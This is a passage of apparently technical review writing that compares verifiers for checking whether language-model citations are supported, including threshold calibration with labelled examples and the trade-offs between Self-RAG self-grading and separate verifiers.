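The choice of verifier can change a study's result. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (July 2026), Goo, Kim and colleagues used five verifiers to check answers that language models had written about scientific papers, some of them using the OpenScholar procedure. The most lenient verifier rated about 3% of citations unsupported, while the strictest rated as much as 18% unsupported.

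They also tested the verifiers on 208 human-labelled pairs from SciFact. The last column is the average of the other two.

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore 3B | 90% | 54% | 72% |
| OpenScholar's citation check | 50% | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 69% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | 63% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 97% | 61% |

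Most of these differences reflect the verifiers' different thresholds for accepting a claim as supported. Three of the verifiers also produce scores, and the researchers measured how often a supported claim scored higher than an unsupported one. The results were 0.88 for AttrScore, 0.90 for DeBERTa and 0.87 for GPT-4o. DeBERTa ranked the claims as well as the others did but had a much higher threshold. Lowering it would fix much of the problem, if the developer has labelled examples to adjust it with.

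Goo and colleagues conclude that strict verifiers produce high rates partly because they reject supported citations. That is plausible, but we can't estimate how many they reject from the SciFact figures, because DeBERTa evidently behaved very differently on SciFact than on the scientific answers. It accepted only 25% of the supported claims on SciFact but more than 80% of the citations in the scientific answers.

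The verifiers also disagreed about which citations to reject. On 300 cited sentences, the researchers measured agreement on rejections as

2a / (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of citations that both verifiers reject, and b and c are the numbers that only one or the other rejects. The result was between 0.27 and 0.30 for each pair of verifiers. For example, if two verifiers each reject 20 citations and have 6 of those in common, the agreement is 12 / (12 + 14 + 14), or 0.30. A majority vote wouldn't settle the matter, because a majority of verifiers can be wrong in the same way.

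Goo and colleagues instead used human labels to set the threshold. They sorted the verifier's scores for n citations known to be unsupported, from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of unsupported citations that the user is willing to miss, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 examples and α at 0.1, k is 90. The program flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th example. On average, this catches at least 90% of new unsupported citations, however the scores are distributed, as long as the new citations resemble the examples.

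The method depended heavily on that condition. It met its 90% target on new pairs from the same dataset, where the unsupported examples were other passages from the right paper and were easy to reject. The same threshold caught only 37% of the unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passages paired with those claims are on the right topic but don't back them. Setting a new threshold with harder examples restores the guarantee, but the program then sends more citations to a person for review.

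### The case for letting the generator grade itself

Self-RAG's self-grading has the obvious advantage of needing little extra computation. The generator has already read the passage by the time it finishes a sentence, so a support token takes only one more prediction. A separate verifier has to read the passage and the sentence again, but a small one is very cheap. At Jev's price, checking a seven-sentence answer would cost about three hundredths of a cent. Self-RAG uses more computation to write several candidates than to grade them.

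Self-grading also happens while the model is writing the answer, so the program can drop a bad sentence before later ones build on it. A separate verifier could do this too if the program paused after each sentence. The pauses would be short with a small verifier, but a large one could slow the answer noticeably.

A single model is also simpler to maintain. A separate model can perform worse when other parts of the system change. SIM-RAG's critic, for example, did much worse after some changes of reranker. But an outside verifier works with any generator, while support tokens need one that the developer can retrain.

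### The case for a separate verifier

The main argument for a separate verifier is that different models make different mistakes, so one may catch what the other misses. For example, Jev was right on 41 claims that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, and wrong on 34 that GPT-6 Astra got right.

Separate models can still share many errors. All five of Godbole and Jia's verifiers gave too much weight to matching words. On pairs where GPT-4o and the original TREC assessors disagreed, Llama 3.1 405B mostly agreed with GPT-4o, even though a different company trained it. Because Self-RAG's critic learned from GPT-4, a verifier from the same model family might repeat some of the mistakes that the support tokens inherited. A developer who wants independent checks would need to measure how often the generator and the verifier misjudge the same sentences.

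A developer can also replace a separate verifier with a better one without retraining the generator, as Hobbs and Hinson stress about the three models in GauntletScore. But the new verifier may be stricter or more lenient than the old one. If a company's measured rate of unsupported citations fell from 18% to 3% after such a change, the new verifier might just be more lenient, and the answers no better. The developer therefore has to recheck the threshold on labelled examples after each replacement.

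Whether outsiders can audit a grader depends at least as much on what its developer publishes as on whether it is a separate model. A separate verifier is easier to audit because outsiders can run it on any sentence and passage and compare it with others on public benchmarks. GauntletScore also records the answers behind each verdict. However, Hobbs and Hinson keep its code, prompts and the identities of its three models secret, so outsiders can check its published predictions but can't rerun the system. Self-RAG's generator is public, so anyone can record the probabilities of its support tokens.

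### The missing comparison

Asai and colleagues had people judge a small sample of Self-RAG's support tokens, but they didn't run an outside verifier on the same outputs. No later study seems to have done so. The evidence for separate verifiers therefore comes from prompted models and from benchmarks on which Self-RAG has no score.

Researchers could easily test Self-RAG's generator on the documents and claims from LLM-AggreFact, using the probabilities of its support tokens to compare its balanced accuracy with MiniCheck's. This would measure how well the generator grades claims it didn't write, but not whether it is less accurate when grading its own.

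That would require people to label several hundred sentences that the generator wrote, including many unsupported ones. Researchers could then compare the generator's grades with those of MiniCheck and of Self-RAG's own critic. The critic would be an especially useful control because the smaller generator also started as Llama 2 7B and learned to grade from the critic's labels. If the critic caught many more of the generator's errors, separation itself would probably be part of the reason. If only MiniCheck caught many more, the likelier reason would be better training for the task.
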